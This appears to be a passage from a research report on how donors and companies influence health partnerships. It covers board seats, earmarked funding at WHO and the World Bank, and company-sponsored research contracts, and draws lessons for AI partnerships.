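| Ordinary rule | 7 of 10 in each group | 4 in one group |
| First fallback | 14 of 20, with at least 6 in each group | 5 in one group |
| Second fallback | 14 of 20 | 7 from either group |
| Last fallback | 11 of 20 | 10 from either group |

At the last stage of the selection, ten donors and one implementer could appoint a director whom the other nine members opposed. This matters for the agenda because the director chooses the staff, who coordinate the papers the board votes on.

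### From seats to influence

In February 2026, the Global Fund's board used its ordinary voting rule to approve "catalytic investments", which pay for work that grants to individual countries cannot cover. Only the United States, historically the largest donor, voted against them, according to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026). Djoko Kamgain (2026), in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*, links the opposition to the package's support for advocacy on behalf of groups at high risk of infection, which the American administration dislikes. The United States could not block the package alone, but no voting rule prevents a donor from giving less next time.

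The same package shows how money can matter more than votes. The board set aside $260 million from the Fund's general resources, and private contributions raised the total to $566 million. Private donors, including foundations as well as companies, supplied 54% of the package, although the foundation and private-sector seats together have only two of the board's 20 votes. The staff told the board that the extra money would pay for components that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Some members warned that earmarks on private gifts could limit flexibility and shift the balance towards catalytic investments. The board kept its vote on the priorities, but private donors influenced how much of the work would happen.

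Funding can also lead to board seats, as Pfeffer and Salancik expected. According to the Global Fund's *Board Decisions*, the board asked its donor group to plan for new public donors to join a voting constituency once they had pledged more than a set amount in two successive funding rounds. Public donors without a vote share a non-voting seat if they have pledged at least $10 million. South Korea became a voting donor member after the February 2026 meeting.

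KFF's interviewees said that committees and working groups do much of the substantive work, so a group with a board seat but no committee place misses the discussion that happens before the full board meets. The Global Fund requires every constituency to have a place on at least one standing committee. At Gavi, the groups represented on the board can choose committee delegates who are not board members but have the same status as other committee members. A company employee serving as one of these delegates could help shape a proposal without appearing in any count of board seats.

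Control of the agenda is concentrated too. At Gavi, the board's secretary prepares it with the chair and vice-chair, and board papers should include the text of the decisions they recommend. Any member may ask the board to take up another matter, but someone has to think of it and prepare the case. At the Global Fund, a Coordinating Group of the leaders of the board and its three committees reviews agendas and work plans. The Global Fund's *Report of the Coordinating Group & the Board Leadership* (2026) describes the group's request for clearer recommended options in board papers. Clearer options help busy members, but they also give influence to whoever drafts them.

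Board members with one vote each may have very different chances of changing a proposal, because they differ in how well they can respond to the board papers. According to GFAN (2025), a network that campaigns for the Global Fund, members usually receive 20 to 30 documents and presentations per meeting. KFF found that civil society members typically had no staff to help them read this material and were often unpaid, whereas officials and foundation employees did the work as part of their jobs. The Global Fund publishes the documents only after the meeting, so outside experts cannot easily help overstretched members prepare.

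A board member's category can also be misleading. Three-quarters of the NGO and community members whom Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée identified came from international NGOs that work with partnerships to carry out programmes. Only seven of the 274 seats belonged to representatives of patients or affected communities. An NGO that depends on a partnership's donors has a reason to avoid displeasing them, even though it counts as civil society. Business seats can be hard to classify too. The Global Fund's private-sector member is the chief executive of Goodbye Malaria, which Shipton lists as a philanthropic foundation, and the alternate is an executive at the drug company Merck.

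Funders can also gain influence by sitting on many boards. The Gates Foundation has a seat on the boards of 19 of the 73 partnerships in Shipton's dataset, almost as many as WHO (21) and the United States (20), while 526 of the 630 actors sit on only one board. A funder with many seats can learn what several partnerships plan before any of them decides. Funders can also gain influence indirectly when partnerships sit on one another's boards. The Global Oxygen Alliance is the only partnership in the dataset without a member from a high-income country, yet 18 high-income actors have some influence over it through the boards of the Global Fund and Unitaid, which help govern it.

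Civil society groups can also have influence without board seats. The State Department runs PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme, and civil society has no vote in it. Since 2013, however, PEPFAR has formally included civil society groups in its annual planning for each country, and its 2014 guidance required country teams to record the groups' comments and how they had considered them. KFF cites an analysis that found the plans for 2020–21 wholly or partly adopted nearly 500 civil society recommendations. How much influence this represents is unclear without the number rejected, but requiring written answers to proposals creates a record of how they were handled, which a board seat does not.

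### Linking boards to decisions

None of the three studies links a board's make-up to what the partnership later funded. Shipton acknowledges this limit and treats seats as a useful proxy for power. Storeng and de Bengy Puyvallée found little evidence in public documents that civil society had directly changed global decisions, and called for researchers to observe meetings, study minutes and interview members. KFF cites research in which civil society engagement led to the adoption of new services, such as community-based HIV treatment. That research covers many kinds of engagement, so it does not isolate the effect of a board seat.

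Shipton has published the list of board members, so a researcher could match it to each partnership's projects. A fair comparison would have to match partnerships by the job they do as well as by their company funding, because partnerships that develop drugs recruit people from the drug industry for their expertise and would fund different work from an advocacy partnership under any board. A researcher could also follow one partnership through a change in its rules. The Global Fund gave affected communities a full vote in 2004, and comparing its decisions before and after could show whether the vote mattered. The organisation was only two years old at the time, so the effect of the vote would have to be separated from everything else that was changing.

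## What happens when donors attach conditions to their money

A donor that loses a board vote can still decide what its own money pays for by attaching conditions to it. WHO is a good place to study this because it has two kinds of income. Member states pay compulsory dues, which WHO can spend on any part of its programme. Governments, foundations and companies also make voluntary contributions, most of which come with conditions. If donors use these conditions to steer WHO, we would expect the two kinds of money to pay for different work.

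### Dues and gifts at WHO

In the 1970s, member states' dues supplied three-quarters of WHO's revenue. In the early 1980s the states stopped raising them except for inflation, and in 1993 they dropped the inflation adjustment. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) compiles WHO's accounts for 2010 to 2021 and finds that voluntary contributions rose from 75% to 88% of the programme budget. Donors specified the use of 91% of this money at the start of the period and 89% at the end.

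The 88% figure is partly a result of the pandemic. Member states approved a budget of $5.8 billion for 2020–21, but WHO received $8.0 billion. Dues of about $960 million were 16% of the approved budget but 12% of the money received. None of the extra money went to the base budget, which covers WHO's ordinary work. Most of it went to emergencies and polio.

Some donors loosened their conditions. Thematic funding, which is partly flexible, grew from $14 million to $480 million over the decade. Fully flexible funding grew only from $235 million to $285 million, and fell to $148 million at one point during that time.

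Sridhar had described the underlying practice in 2012 as "multi-bi financing". Donors send money through a multilateral agency but choose the theme or country it goes to, much as they would in a bilateral programme. To show the effect, Sridhar compared WHO's regular budget for 2008–09, which member states allocate together, with its extra-budgetary money, which donors allocate individually. The dollar amounts in the table are calculated from the percentages and WHO's total budget of $4.2 billion.

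| Purpose | Regular budget ($0.96 billion) | Extra-budgetary money ($3.27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 25%, or $240 million | 60%, or $1,960 million |
| Non-communicable disease | 8%, or $77 million | 3.9%, or $127 million |
| Injuries | 4.7%, or $45 million | 3.4%, or $111 million |

Donors gave non-communicable diseases a smaller share of their money than member states did, as the steering explanation predicts, but they gave a larger sum, which complicates that explanation. Voluntary money cut this work's share of WHO's total spending from 8% to just under 5%, but more than doubled the amount available for it.

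The regular budget is also an imperfect guide to how WHO would spend unrestricted money. Member states knew which programmes donors liked to fund, so they may have steered dues towards the gaps. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much donors changed WHO's priorities. Sridhar judged that the regular budget roughly matched the global burden of disease, which seems generous given that 8% of that budget went to non-communicable diseases.

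The largest private donor had even narrower interests. Kennedy and Thakrar (2025) traced 640 grants worth $5.5 billion that the Gates Foundation made to WHO between 2000 and 2024. According to BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio*, $3.2 billion of that money went to polio. Strengthening health systems received 0.7%, and water and sanitation 0.2%. Non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide, received less than 1%.

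Polio eradication is part of WHO's mission, and member states approve a budget for it, so these grants funded work WHO was already meant to do. But they made some of its goals much easier to pursue than others, and WHO came to depend on the programme. In 2017, member states noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on polio money, and asked the director-general to plan for its decline.

A conventional funder cap would not have caught this, because the foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023, well below the 20% or 25% caps in the earlier examples. A funder can give a modest share of the whole budget and still pay for most of one programme, so a partnership concerned about a particular programme, such as auditing, also needs to cap each funder's share of that programme's budget.

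Kennedy and Thakrar argue that member states forced WHO to depend on donors by failing to raise dues for four decades, and they do not put most of the blame on the foundation. The governments that froze the dues also gave WHO large sums with conditions attached, which suggests that many of them preferred to keep control of the money.

### The attempt to raise untied money

In 2022, WHO's member states agreed to raise their dues in steps to cover 50% of its core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. One expert body had recommended two-thirds, and another thought up to 100% possible. Member states approved a first rise of 20% for 2024–25 and, as WHO (2025) announced, a second 20% for 2026–27.

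Between the two votes, the United States announced that it would leave WHO. It had supplied nearly a fifth of the organization's budget, and the news service Swissinfo estimated the immediate gap at roughly $600 million by the end of 2025. WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. In February 2026, its executive board was reviewing formal notices of withdrawal from the United States and Argentina, according to UN News (2026).

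WHO's budget cut made its dues reform look more successful than it was. Two 20% increases raise dues from about $960 million to about $1.4 billion, which is 26% of the budget WHO first planned and 33% of the smaller one. Losing a donor therefore raised the share by about seven percentage points without adding revenue. Anderson (2025), in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget*, reported a projection of 40%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A partnership that sets a minimum share for core funding should also set a minimum amount, or it can meet the target by cutting its budget.

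These shares are also accurate only if every member pays. By the Assembly of May 2026, unpaid dues had reached $184 million. Think Global Health, a health policy website, reported that the United States owed 75% of the unpaid dues for 2025, but that 46 other countries had failed to pay that year's dues within the year. Dues covered 17% of the base budget, down from 22% for 2022–23, probably in part because of unpaid bills.

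The WHO's remaining money came with more conditions. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* put the share of voluntary contributions earmarked for specific uses at 91%. China had become the largest contributor of dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). The next planned increase in dues goes to a vote in May 2027.

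The shortage of flexible money mattered most in an emergency. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO could not move earmarked money to its response. When it declared another Ebola outbreak an international emergency in May 2026, its fund for the first days of a crisis held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) also reported that WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of the year. It had already given up the scientific leadership of some clinical trial networks, including ones for tuberculosis and newborn health.

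Compulsory dues are the purest form of core funding because the payer cannot attach conditions. But a member can still stop paying, and the only penalty, losing its vote in the Assembly, does not deter a member that is leaving. Even a partnership funded entirely by dues would therefore need reserves.

### The WHO Foundation

WHO has also tried to raise private money through the WHO Foundation, an independent Swiss non-profit that began work in 2020. The Foundation collects gifts from companies and wealthy people, because WHO's rules restrict WHO from approaching them directly. The Foundation's founder, Thomas Zeltner, promised to pass the money on "as flexibly and predictably as possible". But according to the Foundation's *Transparency & Independence*, it sends a letter with each grant specifying how WHO should use the money.

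In *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025) added up the donations that the Foundation had disclosed by June 2024. Donors may ask the Foundation not to publish their names, and most of the money came from donors who had done so.

| Period | Disclosed donations | Share from anonymous donors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2 million | 34% |
| 2022 | $38.4 million | 73% |
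| 2023 | $16.1 million | 87% |
| Whole period | $82.8 million | 62% |

Donors gave just under $40 million for the Foundation's own running costs, more than for any other purpose. Maani and colleagues put this at about 56% of all its funding, but it is 48% of the total they report. In 2023, one anonymous gift of more than $11 million for running costs made up over two-thirds of the year's disclosed donations. Resource dependence theory implies that a donor this large matters even if it never mentions a health topic, because it pays the people who decide which other gifts to seek.

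As of September 2025, the Foundation states on its website that unnamed contributors supplied about 5% of the funds it raised from 2021 to 2024. This is very different from the figure in the earlier disclosures, which covers a different period, and the Foundation does not explain how the two fit together.

The extra year cannot explain the gap. Anonymous donors gave $42 million in 2022 and 2023 alone. For that to be 5% of the total, the Foundation would have had to raise about $840 million over its four years, and it had disclosed only $83 million by the end of 2023. Most of the donors who were anonymous in June 2024 must therefore have dropped out of the later count. The Foundation asks donors for permission before publishing their details, so the most likely reason is that they have since agreed to be named. It may also have changed its definition of "unnamed" or "funds raised". Comparing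 the old and new donor lists gift by gift would show the reason.

The Foundation knows who its donors are. It screens each of them, and a committee reviews gifts above $100,000. This makes agenda capture harder to prevent, because staff know whom they might offend and outsiders cannot check whether a donor's interests match the work. Hiding a donor's identity from staff and publishing it later would be safer, but this would be hard with large gifts.

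The companies that did allow the Foundation to name them show why outsiders want to know who the donors are. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funded WHO's work on communications and digital health, subjects that include health misinformation on social media. In October 2024, the Foundation pledged $50 million to WHO from companies including TikTok and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for work on subjects such as mental health and diabetes. In its announcement, the Foundation named climate change, mental health and medical misinformation as areas where corporate partners were "particularly passionate", and advertised its "unparalleled access to WHO".

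None of this shows that the companies changed what WHO did. Maani and colleagues could not see the agreements behind the gifts, so they could not tell whether WHO staff or the donors had proposed the projects. The Foundation says WHO's programme decisions remain fully independent. The Foundation's screening may stop some gifts that pose a conflict of interest, but the only industries it excludes outright are arms and tobacco. The amounts are tiny compared with WHO's budget, although $5 million could be most of a small department's funding.

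### Whether conditions make projects go worse

In the most careful statistical work on earmarking, Heinzel and colleagues studied 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 at five organisations that lend to poorer countries. They found that earmarked projects performed worse, and they blame the administrative work that conditions create. In 2021, for example, WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements for voluntary contributions to its programmes, and staff had to negotiate and report on each.

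The researchers counted a project as earmarked if any of its money came from a source that donors had restricted, such as a trust fund at the World Bank. Evaluators had rated how well the organisation designed and supervised each project, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 1 to 6. Comparing projects in the same country, sector and year, they found the following differences.

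| Organisation | Projects | Rating of earmarked projects compared with core-funded ones | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 6,246 | 0.07 lower | Yes |
| Asian Development Bank | 832 | 0.03 lower | No |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 251 | 0.20 higher | No |
| African Development Bank | 179 | 0.39 lower | Yes |
| Caribbean Development Bank | 14 | 0.18 lower | No |
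| All five | 7,571 | 0.06 lower | Yes |

A difference of 0.07 is small, the same as if one earmarked project in 14 scored a full grade lower and the rest were unaffected. The World Bank supplies more than four-fifths of the projects, so the overall result mostly reflects that organisation.

These comparisons could mislead if donors earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. Ideally, researchers would assign earmarks at random. As a substitute, they can use an instrumental variable, which is something that makes earmarking more or less likely but has no other link to how well the staff do their work. They use only the differences in earmarking that the instrument predicts and check whether ratings vary with them.

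As their instrument, Heinzel and colleagues used the share of loans of the same type, approved in the same year as each project, that had earmarked money. The World Bank has 17 types of loan, and trust funds support about 80% of traditional investment loans but only about 35% of loans for policy reform. As a simplified example, suppose investment projects scored 0.21 of a grade lower on average than policy reform projects. Investment loans have 45 percentage points more earmarking, so if earmarking were the only cause of the gap, it would lower a project's score by 0.21 divided by 0.45, or about 0.47 of a grade.

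Their estimate with controls was also 0.47, seven times the figure from the simple comparison. Either the simple comparison missed most of the damage, or loan types differ in ways that affect ratings directly, which would invalidate the method. The researchers tried to rule out the second possibility by controlling for the average rating of other projects with the same loan type and approval year. They also calculated that the result would hold if the instrument were modestly flawed.

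The cost figures give more reason for doubt. In the simple comparison, the World Bank spent about 1.5 times as much on supervising an earmarked project as on a similar core-funded one. The instrumental-variable estimate, converted from logarithms, is about 20 times as much, which extra paperwork could not plausibly explain. That estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the loan types capture something besides earmarking. The small drop in ratings and the 1.5-fold cost are therefore safer to rely on than the larger estimates.

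The lower ratings apply to the World Bank's own work on a project. The difference disappeared when Heinzel and colleagues looked at whether projects achieved their objectives. The Bank may compensate by spending more staff time on earmarked projects, as it seems to do for investment loans. If so, donors pay more for about the same results.

Heinzel and Reinsberg (2024), in *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid*, tried to measure projects' local results directly instead of relying on evaluators. They divided poorer countries into 50-by-50-kilometre squares and estimated the size of each local economy every year. They then compared how the economy changed in squares with and without one of 681 World Bank projects meant to raise growth quickly, such as roads and energy schemes. Local output rose by about 10% with a core-funded project and about 5% with one that drew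 on a trust fund.

This method works only if the squares would otherwise have grown at the same rate. But places where the Bank had approved a project and not yet paid out any money already seemed to be growing at a different rate, so the researchers reweighted the data to match earlier growth. Depending on the method, they estimated that core-funded projects raised output by 3% to 10% and trust-funded ones by 1.6% to 5.5%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but core funding did better with every method.

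### What the performance studies reveal about steering

Lower ratings are not evidence of capture, since a project can be well run and still serve the funder's interests. The development-bank studies provide little evidence about whether the projects should have been done.

Earmarked World Bank projects cover a somewhat different mix of sectors from core-funded ones, and are more often in agriculture, health, education and water. Projects aimed at quick growth made up 11% of those with trust-fund money and 15% of those without. Among the growth projects, however, Heinzel and Reinsberg found that the stated objectives of trust-funded projects were no more focused on gender, sustainability or social issues than those of the others. Donors' conditions seem to have affected the kinds of project the Bank took on more than the objectives it set for them.

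A written ban on earmarking may not stop donors from influencing how their money is used. World Bank policies forbid donors to a trust fund from reserving their money for particular activities within that fund, but staff often try to meet such requests through an informal practice called "notional earmarking". Donors can also gain influence by joining supervision visits and lending their own employees to the Bank. The Bank's executive board does not control trust-funded projects, because staff answer directly to the donors. The same could happen at an AI partnership that bans earmarks if its staff depend on the next gift and can privately agree to a company's requests. Publishing all donor requests, including informal ones, would make the ban easier to enforce.

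### Whether tied money is extra money

The best argument for accepting conditions is that the alternative may be no money. Heinzel and colleagues found that, between 1990 and 2020, core funding for development organisations stayed roughly level while earmarked funding grew to about half the total. They conclude that earmarked funding mostly added to core funding rather than replacing it. But core funding would also have stayed level if donors had planned to increase it and then decided to earmark the increase instead.

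Whether tied gifts replace untied money probably depends on the donor. Governments set WHO's dues and could have voted to raise them, so some of their tied gifts replaced untied money. The Gates Foundation pays no dues. If it hadn't made its polio grants, it might have given WHO a smaller sum with no conditions, or spent the money elsewhere. Companies are more like the foundation than like governments, because nobody can oblige them to give.

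Even money that is truly extra can use up core funds, because donors seldom pay the full cost of managing their own projects. Few World Bank trust funds cover supervision. At WHO, dues pay 95% of the staff costs in the base budget because voluntary money is too unpredictable for salaries. Suppose a partnership has 40 in core money and accepts a tied gift of 60. If each unit of the gift costs 0.15 to manage and the donor pays 0.07 of that, the partnership must pay the remaining 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 from its core money, which is 12% of the money it controls.

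Now suppose the same donor would have given 20 with no conditions if the partnership had refused the tied gift. Accepting the tied gift is better only if the tied work is worth more than 24.8, which is 41% of its cost. Each unit of tied money must therefore do more than 41% as much good as a unit the partnership spends as it likes. If the donor pays the full cost of managing the tied work, the threshold falls to 33%. If the donor also would otherwise have given nothing, any useful project is worth accepting, but donors have an interest in claiming that they would have given nothing.

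This calculation leaves out the dependence that a gift of 60 creates. Refusing conditions, as Partnership on AI does for its main corporate gifts, also has a drawback. It may reduce funding, because some companies may give only if they can attach conditions.

Earmarks can also protect work that other funders dislike. Lower-middle-income countries gave WHO more in voluntary contributions than upper-middle-income countries did. Iwunna and colleagues note that the lower-middle-income countries directed most of this money to outbreak and crisis response, and suggest that they may have been trying to counter the influence of wealthy donors. In an AI partnership, a government or foundation could similarly tie its money to independent audits, so that company representatives on the board could not move it to a subject that suited their companies better. A ban on all earmarks would remove this protection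 as well as the danger that earmarks pose.

### How much of this applies to companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns states and foundations. Companies gave only 3% of WHO's voluntary contributions in 2016 and 1% in 2020. Still, drug companies and their foundations gave $51.8 million in 2016, more than the governments of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Central Asia and Eastern Europe combined. Iwunna and colleagues did not examine what the companies' money paid for.

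Conditions set by companies should create the same administrative burden as those set by governments, since their reporting requirements take as much staff time. Their effect on topics is harder to infer from government funding. Governments earmark partly because their parliaments and auditors want to see results, which favours work with quick, countable outcomes such as vaccinations. A company may have that motive and a commercial one too, so its preferred topics could be further from the mission than a government's, or closer if its products need the same research.

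Sweden and Belgium have both decided to restrict their use of earmarked funding as much as possible, which would allow a better test of whether earmarks steer the agencies that receive them. If those agencies began to support different topics once the donors dropped their conditions, that would be much stronger evidence of steering than a comparison of two budgets in the same year.

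## Company-sponsored research: topics, results and contract clauses

WHO receives too little company money for its accounts to show how such money affects an agenda. Sponsored research provides better evidence because companies fund many of the studies of their own products, and researchers have compared these with similar studies paid for by other funders. Some of the contracts have also become public.

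### Effects on results

The strongest evidence concerns drugs and medical devices. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. It pools their figures as risk ratios, which show how often something happened in the sponsored studies relative to the others. For example, if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

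| What the reviewers compared | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results.

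Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives the drug), so careless methods do not explain the gap. These checks do not cover the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A well-run trial of this kind can produce a sound result in the drug's favour without showing whether it beats a rival's. Some of the effect of sponsorship on results may therefore come from the choice of question.

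Results of company-funded trials favour the sponsor less often when other funders share the cost. Among the 409 trials with company funding in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. But companies may pay alone for the trials they most expect to succeed, and highly cited trials are an unusual group.

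The effect of industry funding on results is less certain outside drug and device research. A review of nutrition research found favourable conclusions 31% more often in food-industry studies, but the confidence interval just included no difference. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) examined six outcomes, including heart disease and death from any cause, and found signs of a funding effect only for stroke. Drinkers had a 12% lower risk of stroke in studies with possible industry funding and a 7% higher risk in the others, although the increase was not clearly different from zero.

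### Effects on topics

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 articles on how company sponsorship affects the choice of research topics in any field. According to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, 19 showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Fabbri gave the example of food companies, which tend to fund work on single nutrients rather than whole diets, and this helps them market manufactured products. Seven other articles used internal company documents, which showed efforts to reshape entire fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The remaining ten used surveys and interviews with researchers.

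Research funded by Coca-Cola follows a similar pattern. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) found 389 articles published between 2008 and 2016 that acknowledged money from the company or its affiliates, and used software to group the abstracts by topic. The articles emphasised physical activity and "energy balance", the relation between calories eaten and calories burned, and paid little attention to the role of diet in obesity. The study did not run the same analysis on nutrition research with other funding, so the size of the difference is unknown.

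The effect of company sponsorship on results is better established than its effect on topics, at least for drugs and devices, because reviewers have pooled many comparisons and measured the size of the effect on results. Nobody has a comparable figure for topics, though few people would dispute that companies pay for research relevant to their business. As with tied gifts to WHO, it is uncertain whether the money adds to other work or displaces it, for example by drawing scientists away from studying sugar.

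### Clauses in Coca-Cola's contracts

US Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the food industry, sent 129 freedom-of-information requests about Coca-Cola to public bodies in five countries between 2015 and 2018. The replies ran to 87,013 pages and included five research agreements with four universities in the United States and Canada. The group's co-director and academics in Britain and Italy analysed the agreements. Mahase reported the results in *Coca-Cola contracts could allow it to “quash” unfavourable research findings*.

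The team could check the contracts against Coca-Cola's published principles. The company promised researchers full control of the design, conduct and analysis of their studies, and said it had no right to prevent publication.

Several agreements let Coca-Cola read and comment on a paper before the researchers submitted it. The researchers could ignore the comments, except requests to remove confidential information. In Coca-Cola's agreement with the University of South Carolina's research foundation, confidential information included details of the company's products, its marketing plans and the study protocol. The company could also delay publication for up to 120 days to file a patent or protect other commercial interests.

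Coca-Cola's 2012 agreement with Louisiana State University, for a trial of drinks during exercise in the heat, was stricter. Until the researchers delivered their final report, they needed the company's written approval to publish anything, although the clause specified that the company would not be approving the content. If Coca-Cola ended the trial early, the university had to stop work, return the company's data and hand over all unfinished work.

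Under the South Carolina agreement, Coca-Cola could leave on 15 days' written notice without giving a reason. This right gives a sponsor the most power when it can also take the data. A company that disliked the early findings could then end the study and collect the incomplete work, without needing a formal veto over publication.

The team found no evidence that Coca-Cola had suppressed unfavourable findings. The company dropped a programme on active living at South Carolina after several months of silence, but nothing in the documents linked this to the results. This lack of evidence is hard to interpret because a study that ends early may leave no paper behind, and some universities withheld or redacted documents. A termination clause can also lead researchers to censor themselves, even if no one uses it.

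Researchers could sometimes negotiate contract terms. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company approve or reject any communication that discussed the grant or mentioned Coca-Cola. John Sievenpiper, a professor there, objected that this was "very restrictive" for a supposedly unrestricted grant. The company agreed instead that both sides would consult each other in good faith. A junior researcher would probably have been in a weaker position to object.

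The word "unrestricted" does not reliably describe what a contract allows. Papers from the South Carolina project acknowledged an unrestricted grant, but the university official in charge of sponsored awards had emailed a colleague that the studies were not unrestricted. Coca-Cola's disclosures were incomplete too. When Serôdio and colleagues compared 907 researchers who had written Coca-Cola-funded articles with the 218 researchers on the company's public lists, only 42 names appeared on both. The lists might reasonably have left out junior co-authors, but 152 articles had no author on the lists.

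The five agreements are a small sample from one company, and their terms are common in commercial research contracts. They predate the principles Coca-Cola adopted in 2016, although the company said on its website that the same promises applied to research it had funded since 2010. Coca-Cola told Mahase that it had no right to prevent publication and did not make funding depend on results.

### Publication rights in drug trials

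Ethics committees review the plans of clinical trials before the trials begin, so their files contain many more agreements. For *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues read 647 protocols for trials with some company involvement, which six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to reject a manuscript or at least review it. The wording was often too vague to distinguish the two rights, so it is unclear how many companies could veto publication.

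The restrictions were much more common when a company was responsible for the trial. Of those agreements, 92% restricted the academics, compared with 26% when academics were responsible and a company only helped, for example by supplying the drug. Academics could therefore accept a company's help without necessarily giving up the right to publish.

The study's figures also allow a rough check on whether the clauses kept results out of print. By 2013, journals had published results from 240 of the 393 trials with restrictive agreements (61%) and 28 of the 39 with no restrictions (72%). With only 39 trials in the second group, the gap could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because academics, whose careers depend on publishing, were responsible for most of those 39.

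Kasenda and colleagues could read the agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles did not mention them. In 25 articles, the researchers implied that they had been free to publish, but 18 of those trials' protocols contained publication restrictions. A partnership that relies on researchers to describe their own contracts would miss most of the restrictions, so it would do better to publish the contracts.

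### The alcohol trial that NIH stopped

In 2013 and 2014, officials of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism met alcohol industry groups several times to discuss funding for a trial of moderate drinking. The institute is part of the US National Institutes of Health, which forbids its staff to solicit gifts. According to The BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018), government scientists told executives that the trial could provide the evidence needed "if alcohol is to be recommended as part of a healthy diet".

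The trial would have randomly assigned 7,800 people to have one drink a day or none, then counted new cases of cardiovascular disease and diabetes. KFF Health News' *NIH suspends enrollment in drinking study* put the cost at $100 million over ten years, including about $67 million from five beer and liquor companies. The companies gave the money through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate body that raises private funds for NIH research. The institute planned to contribute $20 million.

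*Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* recounts that the press had revealed the industry funding by July 2017. Enrolment began on 5 February 2018. In March, the New York Times reported the earlier meetings, and NIH suspended the trial on 10 May, when it had 105 participants. On 15 June, NIH announced that it would end the trial, shortly after its advisory council voted unanimously to do so, according to Scientific American. By then, the trial had spent $4 million of public money and $11.8 million of private money, according to DAIC's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018).

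NIH's reviewers objected mainly to how the institute's staff had prepared the call for proposals. Two or three scientists who went on to lead the trial had extensive input while the staff were writing it, and the staff never presented it in an open session of the institute's council. The reviewers also doubted that the trial could reliably detect harms. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) quotes their concern over whether the findings would be "actionable or believable".

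The formal barrier between the companies and the research worked as intended. NIH found that its foundation had acted properly and that the violations took place before the foundation became involved. By then, NIH staff had already presented the trial to the companies as one that might help them. A barrier that takes effect only when funding arrives cannot protect a research question that someone has already shaped to attract that funding.

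The search for company money can bias a trial's design even if no company demands a particular one. *The emperor has no clothes*, a summary of a research programme on the alcohol industry, describes an analysis of a trial where this happened, partly because the search for funding steered the trial away from outcomes that might look bad.

NIH (2018) proposed changes to how it writes calls for proposals. Institutes would discuss each call in an open session, outside scientists would have no direct role in writing it, and the proceedings of any workshops that informed it would be public. NIH also drafted questions for staff about their earlier contact with donors. It planned to keep a central record of partnerships that its institutes had declined for reasons such as reputation, so that each institute would know if another had already turned a donor away.

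The trial's question was reasonable, and public money can pay for research of this kind. The European Research Council is now funding *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, which will follow more than 10,000 drinkers in Spain for four years to compare giving up alcohol with drinking moderately.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new non-profit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Derek Yach, its first president, had helped develop WHO's tobacco control treaty. The foundation's written rules provided for an independent board and research agenda, ownership of its data and freedom to publish. On paper, these terms were much better than those in the Coca-Cola contracts.

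The same month, WHO announced that it would not work with the foundation and urged governments and public health organisations to do the same. In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada pledged not to take the foundation's money.

The critics objected to both the funder and the mission. The foundation wanted to reduce the harm from smoking, partly by studying alternatives to cigarettes, while Philip Morris International was investing heavily in heated tobacco products. The foundation's research could therefore be useful to its funder even if the foundation chose every project independently. Critics also noted that in 2018 the foundation spent more on communications (about $7.6 million) than on research grants (about $6.5 million).

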